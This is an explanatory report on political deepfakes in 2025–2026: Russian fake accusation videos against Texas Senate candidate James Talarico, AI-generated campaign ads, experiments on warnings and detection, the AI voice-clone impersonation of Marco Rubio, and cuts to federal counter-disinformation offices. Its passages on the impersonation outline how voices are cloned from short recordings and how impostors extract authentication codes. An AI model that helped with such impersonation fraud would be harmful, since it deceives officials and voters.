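The most serious case involved James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. On 20 October, two weeks before election day and a day after early voting opened, an X account created the previous month posted two videos that falsely accused him of sexual assault. One was a confession to camera by a supposed former student. A network of 15 bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos, and others then posted it in replies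 to politicians and journalists.

Graphika linked the videos to Storm-1516 within a day. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. But copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had expected such videos by 2020, judged that AI had probably generated the Talarico video. He called another, a mock newscast about the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown, a "fairly low-tech fake". The newscast attributed invented claims to a real former intern of Brown's, who found out that strangers were using her name to attack him.

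Nobody knows how many people watched the Talarico videos, or how many of them were voters. The research company Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views for one video in 24 hours, and Meduza reported more than 1.3 million for one post. But Bloomberg had found days earlier that Russian bots were inflating view counts on X. Clips could reach 200,000 views in an hour and then stop gaining them, with almost no likes or reposts. The Talarico videos probably reached more people than those clips did, because influencers with real followers shared them.

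The federal government was much less visible than in 2024. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond when reporters asked about these. As of the night before the vote, Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, had found no statement naming Russia from CISA, the FBI or the Director of National Intelligence. Shalev's newsletter is hostile to Trump and may have missed something. But three weeks earlier DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, had also reported that federal cooperation with the states and industry was weakening. Rubio had asked in 2024 who would tell voters that a video was fake, and in the Talarico case it was mostly a university laboratory and two private companies.

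Talarico won by about 55% to 43%. Cobler (2026), in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*, noted that Talarico was the first Democrat to win a Senate election in Texas since 1988. The videos did not defeat him, but they may have reduced his vote, and his margin doesn't show whether they did. Himes also said there was no sign that any foreign country had the ability or intention to tamper with the voting itself. Rubio's gravest scenario, a fake combined with hacked voting systems, therefore did not come about.

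### The American campaigns

Americans made far more of the AI content that voters saw in paid advertising. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The total for the whole 2024 cycle was $50,000, and the project thought its new figure was almost certainly too low. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), published after the election, attributed 90% of the ads to groups affiliated with the Republicans. Amos's *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (2026) put that share at about 80% in mid-October.

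These totals include all ads identified as AI-generated, not just deepfakes meant to deceive. In June the group Citizens for Sanity ran an ad showing Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things". It carried no AI disclosure, but few viewers are likely to have mistaken it for real footage. Another ad showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

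An ad from Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, was closer to what Rubio had feared. CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"* (2026) quotes Talarico complaining that it put "words in my mouth". Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, had done something similar in November 2025 with a fake video of Senator Jon Ossoff defending his vote on the government shutdown.

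The foreign and domestic campaigns can't be measured against each other because nobody has published what Russia spent. On the known evidence, American campaigns and their allies were the main source of fake footage of candidates, while Russia concentrated on false witnesses, celebrities and imitation news. Rubio had said in 2018 that the culprit "could be anybody", but he had not warned that a candidate's opponent might buy airtime for a deepfake and name themselves as its sponsor. Naming the sponsor makes a deepfake easy to attribute, but viewers still can't tell from that which words are invented.

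Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded after the vote that the ads had failed. Republicans had paid for most of the ads and lost heavily, which fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, since they might have lost by more without the ads. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, reported on a meeting of researchers held just before the midterms and still considered the technology's effectiveness an open question.

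### Experiments on labels, persuasion and detection

In an experiment, unlike an election, researchers can show the same false claim in different forms to randomly chosen groups. The results on warnings suggest that a prompt official statement might not solve the problem Rubio described. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession after an explicit warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. The people in the videos were strangers, though, and voters already have opinions about well-known candidates, which could make a warning more or less effective.

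Deepfakes do not seem more persuasive than older kinds of lies. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger tested 5,750 Americans with invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Some saw a deepfake, while others got the same story as audio or text. Up to half found the video credible, about the same as for the audio and text. The researchers made their videos with tools from around 2020, so the finding might not hold for the much better deepfakes of 2026.

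People are also poor at spotting fakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, which was not reliably better than guessing. Fake political speeches by familiar people may be easier to spot. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh et al., 2024) tested 2,215 people on real and fabricated speeches by Biden and Trump. Participants did better with sound and pictures than with a transcript, because they relied more on how the words were spoken than on what was said. Fakes with good synthetic voices were harder to detect than those voiced by human impressionists, and synthetic voices have improved since.

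Voters can't safely rely on chatbots to spot deepfakes either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

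### The liar's dividend

Politicians have already used the existence of deepfakes to dismiss real evidence. In August 2024 Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally in Detroit was an AI fake, although thousands of people had been there and several news organisations had filmed it.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can win back support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the denials won back support when people had read about the scandal, but made no clear difference when they had seen it on video. This is reassuring about video for now, but the experiments took place before most people had seen a really convincing AI video, and the advantage of footage over text depends on people trusting it.

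Talarico's spokesman blamed "AI deepfakes" and "foreign bots", and the forensic evidence supported him. But a guilty candidate would have good reason to issue the same statement, and for the first day voters would have little way to tell whether it was true.

### The sceptics' case

The best-known sceptical study is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They reviewed all 78 cases in Wired magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections and found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. They argued that most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to reproduce without AI. Meta likewise reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers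 rated during the major elections of 2024.

More fundamentally, they argue that people accept political falsehoods mainly because these fit what they already think, so a more realistic fake adds little. Linvill told NPR much the same about Russia's videos, saying, "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever". Rubio predicted both that partisans would believe a fake that suited them and that it could change a result. Those predictions conflict if the only people who believe a video already oppose the candidate, because it would then change very few votes.

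Deepfakes could still affect who turns out. Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, thought Russia's last posts before the midterms were meant to influence turnout, by stirring anger and fear more than by changing minds. The review of 78 cases is also dated. It covers a year in which trackers found $50,000 of spending on AI ads by American campaigns, and it includes only fakes that somebody had noticed.

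The sceptics are probably right about the average deepfake in the average race, but Rubio warned about a rare one in a close race, where a very small effect could change the result. To reverse the result in Texas in 2026, a fake would have had to switch about 600,000 votes from Talarico to Paxton. In 2000, George W. Bush won Rubio's home state of Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Switching 269 of them would have reversed that result, an effect too small for any experiment or post-election survey to detect.

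## Rubio as Secretary of State: impersonated by AI, and in charge of the response

Rubio became Secretary of State on 21 January 2025. He later said that within days, foreign ministers were calling the State Department to ask whether he had just texted them. In June an impostor used a clone of his voice.

### The impersonation of June 2025

The State Department described the attempt in a 3 July cable to all its embassies and consulates. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the cable at length. In mid-June, an "unknown actor" opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The name looks like an official email address, but Signal users can choose any display name.

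The impostor contacted at least five people outside the department, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them got voicemails on Signal, and one got a text message inviting them to talk there. The department thought the impostor was probably trying to manipulate them with AI-generated messages, "with the goal of gaining access to information or accounts".

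Hany Farid, the forensics specialist, explained in The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign targeting global officials* that a forger needs only 15 to 20 seconds of someone's speech to clone their voice. The forger uploads it to a commercial service, clicks a button claiming to have permission, and types the message. Voicemail suits this kind of fraud because it isn't interactive, so the fake Rubio never has to answer a question.

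The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) reports that impostors usually move the conversation to an encrypted app after a brief exchange on a subject the victim knows well. They may then ask for an authentication code, which lets them sync their own device with the victim's contact list and find more people to deceive. Some have asked for money or a copy of a passport, and others have asked about trade and security negotiations. The requests for money and passports suggest ordinary criminals, while information about the negotiations would interest a foreign intelligence service.

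One official said the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", according to Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*. That is probably true of the approaches the department knew about, but it may not have known about all of them, because someone who had handed over a code might not have realised it or wanted to admit it.

Nobody seems to have publicly identified the culprit. KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* reports that the cable did not name a suspect. The department mentioned an April phishing campaign in which someone posed as an invented State Department official. Industry partners had linked that campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, but the department treated it as separate, so the link is little evidence of who cloned Rubio's voice. The department thought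 the Rubio case more closely resembled the impersonations of other senior officials that the FBI had been investigating in May. In December the FBI dated that activity back to 2023 and still referred only to "malicious actors".

Rubio responded on 10 July, during a visit to Malaysia, calling such fakes "just the reality of the 21st century" (Psaledakis, *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators*). He expected the same to happen to other people, "because all you need is a recording of someone's voice". He said he generally spoke to his counterparts through official channels to avoid this problem.

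That is sensible practice, but a message from Rubio on Signal was still plausible. In March a journalist had been mistakenly added to a Signal group in which Rubio and other senior officials discussed strikes on Yemen. The group consisted of American colleagues, so it doesn't contradict what he said about foreign ministers, but any would-be impostor could have learned from the incident which app to use.

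### How it differed from his prediction

In 2018 Rubio had imagined a public video released on the eve of an election to deceive voters. The impostor in 2025 contacted a handful of officials privately, by voice and text, and apparently wanted access more than influence. The two cases have little in common beyond the cheap tools.

The defence is also different, and in one way easier. Voters who see a fake of a candidate depend on someone else to expose it, while a foreign minister who gets an odd voicemail can call the State Department, as some did in January. The FBI likewise recommends finding the person's number independently and ringing it. But journalists and researchers never see a private fake, so if the target doesn't check, perhaps nobody will.

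*How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI voice scams* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as calling the use of AI to influence diplomatic decisions "a dangerous escalation". The cable better supports a simpler explanation, that someone was trying to break into accounts, though a minister's account could also be used to influence diplomacy.

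### The Starlink video

An earlier fake of Rubio was much closer to what he had warned about. In early March 2025, a video spread on X in which he seemed to promise to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, the satellite internet service its army relied on. AFP's *Fake Marco Rubio audio on Starlink, Ukraine spreads online* (2025) found that the video began with a real answer from a CNN interview of 28 February, then cut to footage of Trump and Zelensky in the Oval Office while a voice like Rubio's went on talking. Because Rubio's face was off screen by then, the forger only needed to clone his voice.

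Real material made the forgery more credible, as in the attack Rubio had described to the Free Beacon in 2018. The threat also sounded plausible because Washington had just suspended military aid to Ukraine. Versions circulated in French and Polish. In 2019, Stephanie Murphy had asked the House to imagine something very similar.

CNN told AFP on 7 March that the video was "completely manipulated" and had never aired. The State Department pointed to its transcript of the interview, which contains no mention of Starlink. Siwei Lyu, who runs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, judged the audio "very likely AI-generated", partly because the echo and background noise vanished at the cut. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, publicly called the video fake. Debunking the video took at least three days from the first posts AFP cites. The delay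 did no obvious lasting harm in March, but the same response would have been too slow on the eve of an election.

No fake of Rubio from 2026 seems to have attracted similar attention.

### Krishnamoorthi's letter

On 14 July 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Rubio about the June impersonation. He said he had no information that a foreign state was behind the attempt, and asked for answers by 1 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). At a hearing that March, he had used a deepfake of himself to ask a question, to show how easily someone could impersonate a political leader.

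He asked who the suspect was, what the impostor's messages contained, and whether the department was adopting "content authentication protocols", meaning technical ways to prove that a message comes from the person named on it. He also asked about fakes of foreign leaders, and whether the department had an official procedure for deciding if a video was real when it seemed to show a senior Chinese official making a threat. His remaining questions were about planning for diplomatic incidents and about Chinese AI companies.

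Krishnamoorthi's question about procedure is close to one that Rubio and Warner asked in their 2019 letters. It is probably the most important of his questions, because a fake that misleads a government during a crisis could do more damage than one that misleads some voters. If Rubio replied, his reply does not appear to be public.

### The closure of the counter-disinformation office

On 16 April 2025, two months before the voice clone, Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, formally called the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office. Most of its staff had come from the Global Engagement Center, which had a budget of $61 million and more than 120 staff, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. Congress had let the centre's mandate expire in December 2024, and the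 Biden administration then reorganised it under the new name.

Rubio said the office had spent millions of dollars "to actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". His statement gave no details, but he gave some that day in a Federalist article, *To Protect Free Speech, The Censorship-Industrial Complex Must Be Dismantled* (2025). He wrote that the centre had sent social media companies lists of thousands of accounts it called channels for foreign propaganda, some of which had only shared articles or followed certain other accounts. It had also funded the Global Disinformation Index, a British group whose list of the ten "riskiest" American news sites contained only right-wing ones, including The Federalist.

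The charge about the lists of accounts is more serious, since the lists came from the government itself. The funding is weaker evidence of censorship, because Rubio showed that the centre had paid an organisation that rated American outlets, but not that the centre had asked for those ratings.

He then went beyond the centre's record and objected to the government choosing anyone to police disinformation. The problem, he wrote, was "that they were picking anybody to do this at all", not that they had picked the wrong people. He argued that citizens could sift information for themselves, and said the administration would "fight false narratives with true narratives". The article does not mention deepfakes.

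### What happened to the other federal bodies

The State Department office worked mainly abroad, and it would not have been the one to tell American voters about a fake. Four other parts of the government had more to do with that in 2024, and other officials decided what happened to them:

- **The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force** investigated foreign operations and shared what it found with states and social media companies. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February 2025, her first day in office. Her order, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), gave as one reason the need to "end risks of further weaponization".
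- **CISA** put its staff working on foreign disinformation on leave that same month. In March the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of which helped state and local election officials, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm worries* (2025).
- **The Foreign Malign Influence Center**, under the Director of National Intelligence, published regular notices about foreign operations in 2024. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced on 20 August 2025 that she would shrink it and move its functions elsewhere.
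- **The Justice Department's election command post**, a rapid-response operation at FBI headquarters, had gone by April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026) reported that the department had also restricted state officials' access to threat briefings.

The loss of the Foreign Malign Influence Center matters most for Rubio's question about who would tell the public. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* credits the centre with helping to expose the Russian video of torn-up ballots in Pennsylvania in 2024 and publishing the notification process that Haines had cited to Rubio. By law the centre could not formally close before 2028, so Gabbard divided its work among other offices.

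Rubio did not make that decision, but he was well placed to object to it. Trump had named him interim national security adviser that May, after removing Mike Waltz, and the adviser's main job is to coordinate policy between agencies. It is not known whether he objected in private.

### The argument over the cuts

Critics said the administration had destroyed the kind of defences against foreign interference that Rubio once wanted to expand. Just Security described Gabbard's centre as the last federal body dedicated to tracking such interference. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) warned that the government was "underprepared" for the midterms. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said of the State Department closure that Trump was "completely ceding the global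 information space to our adversaries".

Rubio's defenders thought the office was the danger. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it "an un-American assault on free speech" in *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). Lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance (2025), who were suing the State Department on behalf of The Daily Wire and The Federalist, welcomed the closure but feared that a later administration could revive the programme. Texas was also a plaintiff, through its attorney general, Ken Paxton. In 2026, Russia's fake accuser targeted Paxton's Senate opponent.

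Support also came from outside the party. Sullum (2025), a libertarian writer, called the department's work against disinformation "misbegotten" in *Marco Rubio Brags About Defending Freedom of Speech While Eagerly Undermining It*. But he thought Rubio was a poor champion of free speech, because Rubio was trying to deport foreign residents for their opinions about Israel.

The closure is consistent with Rubio's 2023 op-ed and his doubt in 2024 that voters would believe an official warning. The critics also overstate how good the old arrangements were. Even when all of these bodies still existed, Rubio complained that nobody was clearly in charge.

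The case for closing everything is much weaker. In May 2024, Rubio had wanted someone to identify fake videos, which is a much narrower job than rating news sites. In The Federalist, he rejected official judges of disinformation, even for fabricated recordings. He could have closed an office he considered partisan and still proposed a small one to authenticate recordings of candidates, but he is not known to have proposed one.

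### Rubio's actions in 2026

Less than a year after the closure, Rubio sent a cable telling American embassies to start exposing foreign falsehoods. *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'* (Satter, 2026) quotes him as writing that foreign influence operations "pose a direct threat to U.S. national security". He urged diplomats to work with the Pentagon's psychological operations units, and to expose fakes with unspecified AI tools and Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. The State Department defended the cable as an "assertive stance" that would still protect Americans' free expression.

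Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, pointed out that Rubio was asking busy embassies to do separately what the closed office could have coordinated. Uren had dealt with the Global Engagement Center and thought well of it, so he is not neutral, but his objection to Community Notes is good. A note appears only when enough contributors agree on it, and an organised group can block one by faking disagreement. Even a successful note corrects only one post and leaves the accounts behind a campaign in place. He also cited an October 2025 report that the department was considering reviving some of its counter-propaganda offices.

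The cable is the closest thing to a deepfake policy that Rubio is known to have issued in 2026. It was aimed at audiences abroad and did not settle who would warn American voters.

On 22 September Trump made Rubio his permanent national security adviser. Martinez (2026), in *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor*, noted that only Henry Kissinger had held that post while also serving as Secretary of State. Four weeks later the fake accusations against Talarico appeared in Texas. Rubio was by then the official best placed to choose who should speak for the government, but he does not seem to have named anyone or spoken about the videos himself.
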